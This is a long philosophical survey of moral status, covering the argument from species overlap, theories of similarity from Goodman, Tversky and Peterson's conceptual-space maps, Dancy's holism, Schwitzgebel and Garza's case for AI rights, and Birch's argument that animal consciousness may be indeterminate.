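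On Shelly Kagan's (2016) view, which he calls modal personism, a being who could have been a person has a higher status than an animal with the same actual abilities. Suppose a man cannot reason because he was short of oxygen at birth. He would have been able to reason if the birth had gone differently, but no comparable change would have given a pig that ability. If a genetic condition were responsible instead, it would be less clear that he could have been a person, because without the condition a different individual might have existed. Future technology might also make a dog intelligent without turning it into a different dog, in which case the dog too could have been a person.

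David DeGrazia objects that even if the man has had terrible luck, it is unclear why narrowly missing personhood should give him a higher status. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, also disputes Kagan's broader claim that harm to a typical human is morally worse than equally severe harm to a lower animal. Kagan thinks intuitions about certain thought experiments support this claim, but Lloyd argues that they don't.

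Bauer and Svolba consider a ban on exploiting misfortune, under which nobody may use a person in a way that would have been wrong if the person had not suffered the misfortune. They imagine someone who admits that never developing reason is a tragedy for a human, and who proposes testing drugs on such people so that some good comes of it. The proposal is abominable, but its author acknowledges the misfortune. Bauer and Svolba conclude that people object because they already believe these humans have rights, so the misfortune does not explain where the rights come from.

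### Communities and contracts

Warren's Human Rights Principle gives rights to disabled people themselves. Other philosophers offer only what Horta calls honorary consideration, which protects some humans for the sake of others. Jan Narveson, for instance, relies on people's sentimental interest in disabled people. Horta objects that nobody cares about some orphans, while people do care about many animals. He also imagines children created from anonymous donors to serve as slaves or living organ banks, who would have no parents to be upset for them.

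Peter Carruthers gives a different indirect reason. He argues that most people could not accept a rule permitting the abuse of these humans, so the rule would cause social instability. Horta points out that Carruthers tries to argue people out of their concern for animals but not out of their concern for all humans. If Carruthers's theory were correct, both concerns would be mistakes. Horta regards honorary consideration as an ad hoc addition to theories that give the wrong answer without it.

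Warren's principle avoids some of this criticism, but it still depends on a community's acknowledgement, which Norcross shows could be withheld for irrelevant reasons. He imagines a birth defect that causes severe cognitive disability, green skin and no emotional bond between parent and child. People might feel little sympathy for such children, but their skin and their parents' feelings are plainly no reason to give them a lower status than other children with the same disability. T. M. Scanlon's version of the reply doesn't depend on acknowledgement, because he thinks being born to humans is enough to give other humans a reason to treat someone as an equal. McMahan points out that intelligent Martians would not have this reason.

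Bauer and Svolba try to derive equal rights from a social contract. They imagine rational, self-interested people who choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. These people will protect anyone in whom they can recognise themselves. They may recognise themselves in someone because they can imagine living that person's life, as a modern reader can imagine being a pharaoh, or because they see that they would have been in that person's position if things had gone slightly differently.

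Bauer and Svolba argue that nobody can imagine being a cat, because anyone who tries only imagines a rational mind in a cat's body. They admit that nobody can imagine being a human who cannot reason either, for the same reason. But a car crash or a small chromosomal change could have left a person unable to reason, while nothing similar could have made her a cat. The contractors therefore have a selfish motive to protect disabled humans but not cats.

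Some philosophers reply that people are essentially rational beings and could not have existed without reason. Bauer and Svolba answer that a person would still care what happened to the body she grew from or might leave behind. This is plausible for someone thinking about her own future, but it is less clear why it should matter to contractors who do not know who they are. They are asking whose life they may turn out to have, and whether that life could be a cat's depends on how much the veil hides. Mark Rowlands uses a similar contract to argue for animal rights, since there is something it is like to be an animal and contractors can worry about being one.

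Even if Bauer and Svolba are right, their argument does not fully support the usual ranking of humans over animals. They separate justice from the rest of morality and accept that sentience is a reasonable basis for moral concern. They say this concern is enough to condemn much of the current treatment of animals.

### Diamond on eating people

In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Cora Diamond (1978) considers the charge that people are inconsistent when they kill animals for lacking reason but spare humans who lack it too. She rejects the assumption, shared by the argument's supporters and most of these replies, that people spare one another because they have found a property that gives humans a right not to be eaten. She points out that people do not eat their dead either, even someone who has died in an accident and whose flesh is perfectly good. A corpse has no interests and cannot suffer,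 so neither sentience nor reason explains the rule against eating people.

Diamond thinks that people learn what a human being is partly by learning how to treat one. They give humans names and funerals, and do not regard them as food. On this account, a severely disabled person is already included, and nobody needs to show that she resembles a rational adult. Diamond does not use this point to defend eating meat, but she thinks that criticism of it has to draw on other parts of people's lives with animals, such as the way they treat a pet or see an animal as a fellow creature. *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (2008) builds on her paper to argue that being human has an important role in moral thinking.

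Diamond's account seriously challenges the consistency form, which assumes that only a difference in properties can justify a difference in treatment. It is a weaker objection to the reductio. A farmer who says that he may kill pigs because they cannot reason has himself appealed to a property, so he still has to explain why he would not kill a human who cannot reason. The account also helps little when people disagree about who counts as a human being in Diamond's sense. Philosophers who share her approach are divided over early embryos, and they cannot settle the question by pointing to what everyone learns.

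### Disabled people as test cases

Disability scholars object to the comparison itself. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who has written about raising a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, questions whether any actual human fits the philosophers' description. McMahan replies that some very probably do, because the brain develops gradually and its development can stop before the relevant capacities appear. But his argument would not show which people lack those capacities. Families and professionals often report that, as they spend time with someone who at first seemed unresponsive, they recognise more of her wishes and moods.

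Philosophers can stipulate that they are discussing an imaginary person with no self-awareness. Kittay answers that readers will apply the description to real people anyway, harming those people and their families. The harm does not depend on the philosopher's intentions. Someone who compares a disabled person with a pig to help the pig has still treated the person's status as open to question, and an audience may lower the person's status instead of raising the pig's.

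Rivera (2025) traces the supposed marginality of disabled people to ranking humans by cognitive ability, and objects to presenting disability as a misfortune. This criticism also applies to some of the argument's opponents. Kagan defends a disabled person's moral status by appealing to what she could have been, and Bauer and Svolba by appealing to a fate that others narrowly escaped. Both defenses rely on describing her life as one that went wrong.

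None of this shows a fault in the logic of the reductio, which needs only one human who lacks C. Its supporters could use infants instead, but an opponent would reply that infants will develop C. Supporters would then have to cite an infant with a fatal illness or return to disabled adults. The objection gives them a reason to argue directly from suffering whenever they can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests protecting disabled people by presuming that every human has full moral status, perhaps even making that presumption impossible to rebut. People tend to underestimate those with cognitive disabilities, and wrongly denying someone's status does terrible harm. Treating a person as capable of taking part in human life can also help her to do so. But if the presumption rested only on the risk of error, better tests could remove the need for it, and defenders of human equality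 don't mean equal status to depend on the quality of our tests.

### How much the argument can prove

Horta prefers the name "species overlap" to the older "argument from marginal cases" partly because humans who lack a capacity are fully human. In *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* (2014), he also argues that the older name hides how widely the argument applies, because it makes people think only of capacities when humans also differ in their relationships. If someone says that animals matter less because they have no bonds of affection or solidarity with humans, some isolated humans have no such bonds either.

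As Faunalytics' *Species Overlap* summarises the paper, Horta thinks the argument proves that if people can check a criterion, and it does not simply define the favoured group as human, it cannot exclude all animals without also excluding some humans. Horta does not think this proves how anyone must treat either humans or animals. To reach a conclusion about animals, Horta adds that all humans who can suffer or flourish deserve full consideration, and that the best explanation is the harm they would otherwise face, which sentient animals face too.

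The restriction to humans who can suffer or flourish matters because sentience does not cover every human either. An infant with anencephaly may have no experiences at all. Horta can accept that such an infant has no interests to consider, but someone who wants a property that gives every living human equal status cannot. *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* adds that supporters of sentience have not done enough to show that it is all-or-nothing and so able to support basic equality. Membership of the human species would include every human equally. But whether that membership matters is in dispute, and the overlap between humans and animals in other respects cannot settle it.

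## Which similarities count, and can they be measured?

The dispute over species membership is part of a wider problem. Every argument from an agreed case to a doubtful one relies on a resemblance between the two, but any two things resemble each other in countless ways. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Nelson Goodman (1972) concluded that philosophers cannot trust claims of similarity. He was writing about pictures, metaphors and scientific prediction, but his objection applies equally to the claim that a crab deserves concern because it is like us.

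### Goodman's objection

Goodman tries several definitions of similarity and rejects each. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. A natural compromise is to call two things more alike when they have more properties in common.

Goodman replies that if we count shared properties, a human is exactly as similar to a rock as to a dog. He treats a property as a class of things, so being red is belonging to the class of red things. In a universe containing only a human, a dog and a rock, the human and the dog share two classes, one with just the two of them and one with all three. The human and the rock also share two. A universe of *n* things has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty classes, and any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either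 in or out of a shared class.

The obvious reply is that most of these classes are not real properties. Nothing unites humans and rocks but excludes dogs, except someone's decision to list them together. Goodman therefore considers counting only the important properties, but he thinks importance changes with context and interest. At an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about who owns it. He also describes three glasses containing water, hydrochloric acid, and water with a drop of red dye. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but to a thirsty person the two glasses of water are more similar.

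The glasses example makes the objection less damaging than Goodman intended. Once someone wants a drink, there is a correct answer about which glasses are alike in the way that matters. In ethics, people are asking which beings they owe something to, and that purpose may also determine which similarities matter, even if people disagree about which ones do. A claim of similarity is incomplete if it doesn't say in what respect things are alike, but that respect can be supplied.

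But Goodman also argues that once we name the respect in which two things are alike, we no longer need to mention similarity. To say that a crab and a human are alike in being sentient is only to say that both are sentient. If sentience is what matters, the crab matters because it is sentient, and its likeness to a human adds nothing. DeGrazia and Millum can accept this, since they use resemblance to humans only as evidence that an animal feels pain. The argument is a more serious problem for Wetlesen, who thinks the strength of people's duties to an organism depends on how closely it resembles a moral agent.

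A casuist can reply that comparison is useful when nobody yet knows which property matters. Someone may be sure that kicking a dog wrongs the dog without being sure why, and comparing the dog with other cases may help her find out. But rival criteria can fit all the cases people agree on and still give different answers about an embryo or an unresponsive patient. Goodman makes a parallel point about prediction. Measurements that lie on a straight line also lie on many different curves, each of which predicts a different next point. Whatever the next measurement is, it will lie on some curve that passes through all the earlier ones, and so resemble them in that respect.

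The agreed cases may not have a relevant property in common. Goodman imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Warren's theory allows for something similar, because she recognises several separate grounds for moral status. If she is right, a search for a property that all moral patients share could fail even though each of them has a good claim to concern.

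### Dancy's holism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects the usual assumption that a property found to explain why the agreed cases matter will count in the same way elsewhere. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature can be a reason in one case and no reason at all, or even an opposite reason, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to give it back to him. But if the borrower discovers that the lender stole it from a library, Dancy thinks she no longer has any reason to return it to him. An atomist, who thinks reasons keep their force everywhere, would say she still has the reason but the library's claim outweighs it.

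Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that allow them to count. A promise gives someone a reason to do what she promised, but if somebody forced her to make it, it may give her no reason at all. The absence of force is not a further reason to keep the promise. Dancy calls it an enabler, and he uses "disabler" for a feature that stops a reason from counting.

These examples are about reasons for action, but they suggest a way to resist extending moral status. Wetlesen argues that plants have moral status because they strive to maintain themselves, as animals do. A holist could agree that an animal's striving counts in favour of concern, but only because the animal is conscious. Consciousness would then be an enabler, and the same striving in an oak would give no reason to protect the oak for its own sake. The potential to reason might likewise count in an infant who already has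 experiences but not in an early embryo.

Holism also casts doubt on a common test of relevance, in which a philosopher compares two cases that differ in only one respect. If her verdict is the same in both, she concludes that the difference doesn't matter. Kagan, in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), objects that this test assumes each factor adds a fixed amount, whereas one factor may multiply another. Suppose, for illustration, that a being's moral weight is the complexity of its mind multiplied by 1 if it is conscious and by 0 if it is not. Two unconscious machines with complexities of 2 and 9 would both have a weight of 0, so comparing them would suggest that complexity is irrelevant, even though two conscious animals with the same complexities would have weights of 2 and 9.

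If holism is true, nobody can infer that a property matters in a crab merely because it matters in a dog. But Dancy allows that some features are default reasons, which count unless a disabler stops them. A casuist can therefore presume that such a feature counts in a new case, and an opponent can rebut the presumption by naming a disabler.

Some philosophers think that holism is compatible with general principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the enabling conditions, as in "striving matters in conscious organisms". Dancy thinks we have no reason to expect a finite list of such conditions. Another reply is that the property only seems to change its force because people have described the reason badly. Healing, for instance, may never have mattered for its own sake, even in animals.

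Suffering is the hardest case for a holist. Some people believe that a murderer deserves to suffer in prison, and that nobody has a reason to relieve his suffering. Even they would usually accept that guards who tortured him for fun would wrong him. His guilt may cancel a particular reason for helping him, but it does not stop him from being a moral patient. So a property could make the same contribution to moral status in every case, even if the reasons for action that it provides vary.

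### Looking for a difference

Some arguments for extending concern do not need a list of relevant properties. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza make such an argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015).

1. If one being deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not, a relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. There could be artificial intelligences that do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
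3. So there could be artificial intelligences that deserve the same consideration as human beings.

The first premise is a version of the principle of formal equality. It lets people argue for including a being without knowing exactly why humans matter, because whatever the reason is, it will also apply to a being with no relevant difference from humans. The argument also doesn't require anyone to measure overall resemblance, so Goodman's arithmetic is irrelevant to it.

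People still have to decide which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza think only psychological and social properties can directly affect how much consideration a being deserves. In their view, a silicon body matters only if it changes what the being can think or feel, or how it relates to others. Someone who thinks biological life or human parentage matters for its own sake will reject the second premise.

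Schwitzgebel and Garza consider several proposed differences between AIs and humans. One is that people could copy an AI, so no individual AI would be as precious as a human. They answer that some possible AIs could not be copied, and one example is enough for their argument. Another is that an AI would owe its existence to its makers. But creating a child does not give parents a right to end the child's life, and Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creators, like parents, have greater duties to what they create.

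A holist can accept the first premise, because two beings alike in every respect, including every enabler and disabler, must have the same status. Holism makes the second premise harder to establish. A metal hip does not lower a person's status, but a holist cannot infer from this that an entirely metal body would make no difference. If she claims that it would make a difference, she should still have to explain why. Otherwise a racist could use holism to claim that skin colour matters only in combination with some other feature, without identifying that feature.

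The argument is most useful for beings that are nearly identical to humans in mind and social life. A crab differs from a human in many ways that could matter, so an opponent can easily point to one. To say how much a partial resemblance counts, people need a way to combine the similarities and differences between two beings.

### Tversky's contrast model

The psychologist Amos Tversky developed a formula for such combinations. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, wanted to describe how people judge similarity, and he did not claim that they ought to judge it this way. In his contrast model, shared features increase similarity and unshared ones reduce it:

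s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

- s(a,b) is how similar *a* is to *b*. The thing someone is asking about is *a*, and *b* is the standard of comparison.
- A and B are the sets of features that the person uses to describe *a* and *b*.
- A∩B contains the features that both have, A−B those that only *a* has, and B−A those that only *b* has.
- f measures how prominent a set of features is in the comparison. In the simplest version, it just counts them.
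- θ, α and β are the weights that the person gives to the shared features, to those only *a* has, and to those only *b* has.

Suppose someone describes a human with ten features and a crab with four. They share three, namely a nervous system, reactions to injury and the ability to learn. Let f count the features, and let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. If she asks how similar the crab is to the human, the crab has one unshared feature and the human has seven:

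s(crab, human) = 3 − (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 7) = 0.8

If she asks how similar the human is to the crab, the weights on the unshared features change places:

s(human, crab) = 3 − (0.8 × 7) − (0.2 × 1) = −2.8

The crab is more similar to the human than the human is to the crab because α is larger than β. Tversky thinks people concentrate on the thing they are asking about, so its distinctive features count for more. If both weights were 0.5, the score would be −1 in either direction.

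His experiments with Israeli college students support this explanation. He used 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. Of 69 students who chose between two ways of stating a comparison, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. Psychologists have since found that direction also affects comparisons between humans and animals.

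Tversky found that simply counting features could predict people's similarity ratings fairly well. One group of 48 students rated how similar 12 vehicles were, such as a bus, a raft and a sled, while another group of 40 listed each vehicle's features. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number they didn't share.

The contrast model's scores can't be read as degrees of moral status, because its scale has no natural zero. A score of 0.8 does not give the crab 80 per cent of a human's status, and −2.8 does not mean that humans lack any resemblance to crabs. A rule like Wetlesen's, which makes duties proportional to resemblance, needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Tversky also describes a ratio model, whose scores fall between 0 and 1. It divides the measure of the shared features by the sum of that measure and the weighted measures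 of the unshared features. With the same features and weights, the crab's similarity to the human is 0.58 and the human's similarity to the crab is 0.34. But someone would still have to explain why 0.58 should correspond to any particular amount of concern.

The formula can also lower a being's score for the wrong reasons. If the crab has a sense that humans lack, adding it to the list reduces the crab's similarity to the human from 0.8 to 0, though an extra sense is no reason to care less about the crab. She could avoid this by setting α to zero, or by listing only morally relevant features. If she thinks that only sentience matters, she can set f to 1 for sentience and 0 for everything else. A sentient crab then scores 1, and a non-sentient crab scores −0.2. These scores match her view, but only because she decided in advance that sentience was all that mattered.

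Simple counting also conflicts with Dancy's holism, because each shared feature adds the same amount whatever accompanies it. If self-repair matters only in conscious beings, a crab and an oak should not get equal credit for it. Tversky's general theory does not require simple addition, so f could give a special value to self-repair and consciousness together. But ten features have 1,023 possible combinations, and people would need to make moral judgements about many of them before using the formula.

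*On the similarity of features* criticises Tversky's model because people already rely on judgements of similarity to identify features. In the example, the crab and the human share "reactions to injury" only if a crab's attempt to escape and a human's cry of pain are similar enough to count as the same feature. A sceptic could list them as two different features and so lower the crab's score before applying any weights.

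### Peterson's geometric method

Another way to represent similarity is as distance on a map. The philosopher Martin Peterson does this in *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), inspired by Peter Gärdenfors's theory that people organise concepts as regions of a space. Peterson (2017) also introduced the method to Swedish readers as a tool for problems in applied ethics.

Peterson's paradigm cases are situations, not beings. He identifies the moral principle that best explains the verdict in each, and asks people how morally similar various other cases are to one another. A statistical technique called multidimensional scaling turns their answers into a map on which similar cases lie close together. Each new case then falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest. This divides the map into areas called Voronoi regions, like the districts a city would have if every household had to use the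 nearest post office.

He proposes five principles for technology, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. One paradigm case for autonomy is internet censorship in China. Ideally, only the nearest principle decides a case. In medical ethics, by contrast, people usually balance several principles against one another.

Peterson built the method for moral principles, so applying it to moral status means adapting it. The points on the map represent beings instead of situations, and the choice is between two verdicts, patient and non-patient, instead of five principles. Suppose the first axis measures signs of pain and the second measures the ability to learn. Place a clear moral patient at (8, 6), a clear non-patient at (1, 1) and a doubtful being at (4, 4). By Pythagoras's theorem, the doubtful being's distance from the patient is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47,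 and its distance from the non-patient is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. It is slightly closer to the non-patient, so the method classifies it as a non-patient.

Now suppose someone thinks learning deserves twice as much weight and doubles every score on the second axis. The distances become √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 and √(3² + 6²) = 6.71, so the method now includes the being, even though nothing about it has changed. Any weight above about 1.18 on the second axis reverses the verdict.

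| Choice | Distance from patient | Distance from non-patient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 4.47 | 4.24 | Excluded |
| Second axis doubled | 5.66 | 6.71 | Included |
| Clear non-patient placed at (0, 0) | 4.47 | 5.66 | Included |
| Differences on the two axes added together | 6 | 6 | Tie |

A person must choose the weights before she can draw the map, so she cannot learn the right weights from it. Whether learning should count for as much as signs of pain is a moral question, and her weights reflect her answer. The same is true for anyone who relies on overall similarity, as the essayist Brian Tomasik does when he considers which simple systems might suffer.

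The method also lets a score on one dimension offset a score on another. A being at (6, 0) shows many signs of pain but cannot learn. On the original map it is closer to the non-patient (5.10) than to the patient (6.32), so its inability to learn is enough to exclude it. Someone who thinks sentience is sufficient for moral status should reject this result. She could remove the second axis, but then she would need only a scale for the evidence of pain rather than a map.

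Shrader-Frechette, in a 2017 review of *The Ethics of Technology*, uses Goodman's objection against Peterson's version. She thinks it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person might compare their fairness while another compares the risk of catastrophe, and averaging the two answers would mix judgements about different things. Peterson doubts that people can compare cases accurately on dimensions chosen for them in advance, so he has researchers interpret the dimensions afterwards. Shrader-Frechette replies that this doubt gives no reason to think people can reliably judge an unspecified moral similarity.

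She also objects to the brief descriptions of the cases. Peterson's account of greenhouse gas emissions mentions sustainability but leaves out the unequal harm to poorer countries, so readers have little reason to choose fairness. Brief descriptions could also skew judgments of moral status. A crab would seem closer to a human if its description mentioned only its nervous system and response to injury than if it mentioned only its shell and number of legs.

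In another review of the book, Shea (2019) argues that Peterson does not avoid weighing considerations against one another. People still disagree about which paradigm is nearest and how to interpret the principles, and settling these disagreements requires the same kind of judgement as weighing. Shea also points out that only 41 per cent of the professional philosophers in one of Peterson's studies applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson regards as a paradigm for it. If most experts would classify a case differently, it is a poor starting point for classifying others.

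### Testing the method

In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) tested whether people share a moral map. They surveyed 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University online and kept 392 responses after removing students who failed attention checks, did not understand the instructions or admitted making too little effort. The students read ten cases of about 100 to 200 words, two for each of Peterson's principles. They rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale and chose which principle, if any, should apply to each case. Some rated the pairs before seeing the principles, and the rest afterwards.

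The average ratings produced similar maps in both groups, with the two cases for each principle close together, so the students who had not yet seen the principles noticed much the same resemblances as those who had. For all ten cases, students most often chose the principle the researchers had intended, though the share who did so ranged from 46 to 86 per cent.

Individual students agreed much less. The average correlation between two students' similarity ratings was 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, and 9 per cent of students matched all ten cases with the intended principles. Yet the reliability of the average ratings was 0.99, so another large sample of similar students would probably produce almost the same averages. Reliability can be this high despite the low agreement because averaging cancels out many individual differences. By the standard formula, 173 people whose ratings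 have an average correlation of 0.29 give a reliability of about 0.99.

Verheyen and Peterson think the stable map answers Shrader-Frechette's claim that people's answers have too little in common to combine. The map's stability shows that the ratings are not random, but it does not prove that the students judged similarity in the same respects, because a population with a fixed mixture of approaches would also have a stable average. Shrader-Frechette's objection remains strongest for individuals, who cannot assume that the group's map represents their own reasons.

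The map was also less stable in other conditions. With only two dimensions, the cases about autonomy and fairness were hard to separate. When the researchers used one paradigm per principle instead of two, most of the maps were no better than shuffled ratings could have produced. Between 30 and 50 per cent of maps from samples of 20 students failed at least one statistical test, whereas most maps from samples of 80 passed.

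The experiment included no cases about which beings have moral status, so it does not show that people share a map of moral patients. Even if they did, the map would describe only what people believe. Verheyen and Peterson accept that moral conclusions do not follow from descriptions alone. Anyone who uses the average judgements as a guide to new cases must also assume that those judgements are reasonably accurate.

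A more modest use of a map does not need this assumption. Verheyen and Peterson suggest checking whether people apply the same principle to cases they consider similar. Someone who places crabs and lobsters close together, but objects only to boiling lobsters alive, would have to explain the difference or change one of her judgements. She could do this using only her own map.

Collecting thousands of ratings is expensive, so *Cheaper Spaces* proposes using existing computer models that represent word meanings as positions in a space. Some of these models approximate human similarity judgements quickly and cheaply. For moral status, they would estimate what people think, but would not show that the resemblances people notice are the right ones.

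### When the paradigm is an area

If each paradigm is a single point, every boundary is sharp. In *Vagueness: A Conceptual Spaces Approach* (2013), Igor Douven, Lieven Decock, Richard Dietz and Paul Égré explain how borderline cases can arise. They point out that a concept often has many equally good examples. People would accept a range of shades as typical reds, for instance, so the paradigm is an area rather than a point.

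They pick one point from each paradigm area, draw the boundaries between concepts, and repeat this for every possible choice of points. Cases that fall under the same concept every time are clear, and the rest are borderline.

For example, suppose the earlier map has two clear patients, at (8, 6) and (7, 5), and two clear non-patients, at (1, 1) and (0, 0). The doubtful being at (4, 4) is 4.47 and 3.16 from the patients, and 4.24 and 5.66 from the non-patients. Of the four possible pairs of one patient and one non-patient, the being is closer to the patient in three and closer to the non-patient only when (8, 6) is paired with (1, 1), so it is a borderline case.

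Verheyen and Peterson explain that the proportion of choices, three quarters in this example, can serve as a rough measure of how far a concept applies. The figure describes indeterminacy in the concept, given these paradigms. It is not a 75 per cent chance that the being has experiences, because the procedure assumes that the being's position on the map is already known. It also does not imply that the being's interests deserve three quarters of the usual weight, and people would need a separate argument to turn the figure into a rule about how to treat the being.

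The procedure works well for typical reds, which are all close together, but clear moral patients can be very different from one another. Suppose people add a dog at (4, 3) to the clear patients. The dog lies 5 from the patient at (8, 6) but only 3.61 from the non-patient at (1, 1), so when those two points are chosen, it falls on the non-patient side. The procedure therefore classifies the dog as borderline, even though everyone agreed it was a clear case. Adding paradigm patients can also never turn a doubtful being into a clear patient, because a clear patient must be closer to all of them than to any non-patient. A casuist who is sure about dogs would more naturally compare a new being with the nearest agreed case. She would include the being at (4, 4), which is only 1 away from the dog, but her rule makes the boundary between patients and non-patients sharp again.

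## What if traits that go together in humans come apart in other beings?

Many people would want a map of moral patients to have an axis for consciousness. How they define that axis makes little difference among healthy adult humans, who have both the abilities that go with consciousness and the brain tissue that supports those abilities in humans. A crow may have many of the abilities without the tissue. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) argues that, on one popular theory of the mind, there may be no fact about whether such a bird is conscious. If so, there may also be no fact about how much its interests count.

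### Birch's argument

Let F be whatever functional property goes with consciousness in humans. A functional property depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Let N be the neural mechanism that carries out F in a human brain. Birch argues as follows.

1. If a being's interests register in conscious experience, for example as pain or pleasure, they deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious.
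2. Many animals other than mammals treat some things as good and others as bad. Whether their interests register in conscious experience depends on whether these states are phenomenally conscious.
3. The concept of phenomenal consciousness is indeterminate between F, which many of these animals share with humans, and N, which they lack.
4. So for many of these animals, it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

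The first premise leaves open whether a being without consciousness has any interests that matter. Birch supports the premise with a hospital case. If doctors discover that a patient they thought permanently unconscious is sometimes aware, her interest in food and water gains priority.

Birch says that interests must *register* in experience because consciousness alone seems to add little. An animal whose only experience was of a slight brightness would hardly have a stronger claim to moral concern than one with no experience. Feeling good or bad is not essential, though. David Chalmers imagines a Vulcan who sees, thinks and pursues projects without ever feeling pleasure or pain, and it would still be wrong to destroy him for no reason. Birch thinks this is because the Vulcan consciously notices whether his projects succeed.

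An experiment on pygmy octopuses illustrates the second premise. Octopuses injected with acid groomed the injured spot, stopped when given a local anaesthetic, and came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. They evidently treated the injury as bad. But some evidence suggests that people respond more strongly to larger sums of money even when they see the amounts only subliminally, so a brain may be able to register value without any experience of it. The octopuses' behaviour therefore doesn't establish whether the injury felt bad.

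The third premise is the most contentious, and Birch thinks it follows from type-B materialism.

### Type-B materialism

Materialists hold that conscious experiences are physical. Their opponents point out that someone could apparently know every physical fact about a brain in pain and still wonder why the pain feels like anything. She can also imagine a zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. Dualists conclude that experience is something in addition to the physical.

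Type-B materialists agree that nobody can deduce the feeling of pain from the physical facts, but they deny that this makes the feeling something separate from the physical state. A reader might know a lot about both Samuel Clemens and Mark Twain without realising that they were the same man. Similarly, on the type-B view, people can think about pain in scientific terms or by attending to what it is like to have it, and they cannot tell from either way of thinking that both are about the same state.

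Phenomenal concepts are the concepts that people form by attending to their own experience. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau (2003) compares them to quotation marks. Just as someone can refer to a word by putting it in quotation marks, she can refer to an experience by having or imagining it and thinking "that experience". Her thought doesn't describe any neurons or anything the experience does.

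This explains how a materialist can take zombies to be imaginable but impossible. It also leaves little to determine what the concept refers to. People's beliefs about a thing usually help determine what they are talking about, as when people use "platypus" and believe that platypuses are egg-laying mammals. But many people believe that consciousness is irreducible and that physics could never explain it, and type-B materialists think these beliefs are false. Nor can people defer to experts, as they do when they use the word "arthritis" without knowing exactly what it is, because the textbooks refer readers to their own experience.

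Birch thinks type-B materialists can say only that the concept refers to the physical property it tracks, which is the one present in all the states a person would call conscious in her own case and absent from the rest. But both F and N fit that description.

### Too many candidates

One candidate for F is entry into a global workspace, a system that broadcasts information to the parts of the mind that reason, remember and speak. In humans, N would be the network of neurons that does the broadcasting. Birch thinks it unlikely that many other animals share N, because the evidence closely links human consciousness to the neocortex, a brain region that evolved after mammals separated from other lineages, though these animals may still have F. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene would not be surprised to find a similar workspace in all mammals and probably in many birds and fish, and he thinks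 machines could have one too.

If all mammals have N, a rat has both properties, so it is conscious whichever one the concept refers to. An animal with neither property is not conscious on either reading. Only beings with F but not N are indeterminate cases. There could be a great many of them, whereas ordinary vagueness along a series might affect only a few species near the boundary.

Papineau argues that more experiments would not help. Researchers identify the physical basis of pain by finding what is present when people say they are in pain and absent when they say they are not. This method can eliminate many candidates, but any physical property that passes the test comes with a structure that also passes. To separate the two, Papineau imagines a silicon doppelganger with the same structure as a human but a different chemistry. If pricked with a pin, it will say "I am in pain". Its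 structure guarantees that it will say this whether or not it feels anything, so its testimony is not evidence of whether it feels pain.

Papineau trusts other people's reports because he has reason to think that humans are physically alike in the relevant ways. He admits that if men and women turned out to have different neurons for pain, organised in the same way, women could not take men's reports at face value, since pain might depend on the neurons. But such a discovery would lead few people to doubt that men feel pain, and their confidence suggests that they already care more about how the neurons are organised than about which neurons they are. Papineau could reply that their confidence comes from a habit of assuming that all humans are alike inside, and that the discovery would undermine it.

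The philosopher Ned Block holds that there is a fact about whether consciousness is F or N, though we cannot know it. Papineau agrees that our inability to answer the question does not by itself show that there is no fact, but he argues that the concept of consciousness is too imprecise for there to be one. He compares it to an Arctic people's traditional word for whale oil after traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word applied to the new product if it referred to anything with that look and use, but not if it referred only to a substance from whales. The way people had used the word did not settle which it referred to, so even God could not have said whether the new product was really whale oil.

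### "That sort of neighbourhood"

Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *The Positive Semantic Argument*, a post for The Brains Blog. In his example, someone moving to a new city visits an area and says, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live!" She could not say exactly what she likes about it. The question of whether a second neighbourhood is of that sort still has an answer, because it depends on what someone with her dispositions would judge if she saw it.

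Birch adds a detail to clarify the parallel. Suppose that in her own country, the areas she picks out all have little poverty and few guns, and the two always go together. In another country, some areas have only one of these features. We could still find out what she means by "that sort" by showing her those areas.

Carruthers thinks the concept of consciousness works like the phrase "that sort", since a person forms it by attending to her experiences and thinking of "states like this". To find out whether a monkey has such states, she would need to apply her concept from inside the monkey's mind. But a mind that could do this would be able to reflect on its own perceptions, and he assumes the monkey's mind cannot. There is no answer to what she would judge there, because a monkey that could make the judgment would have a very different mind from the one she asked about.

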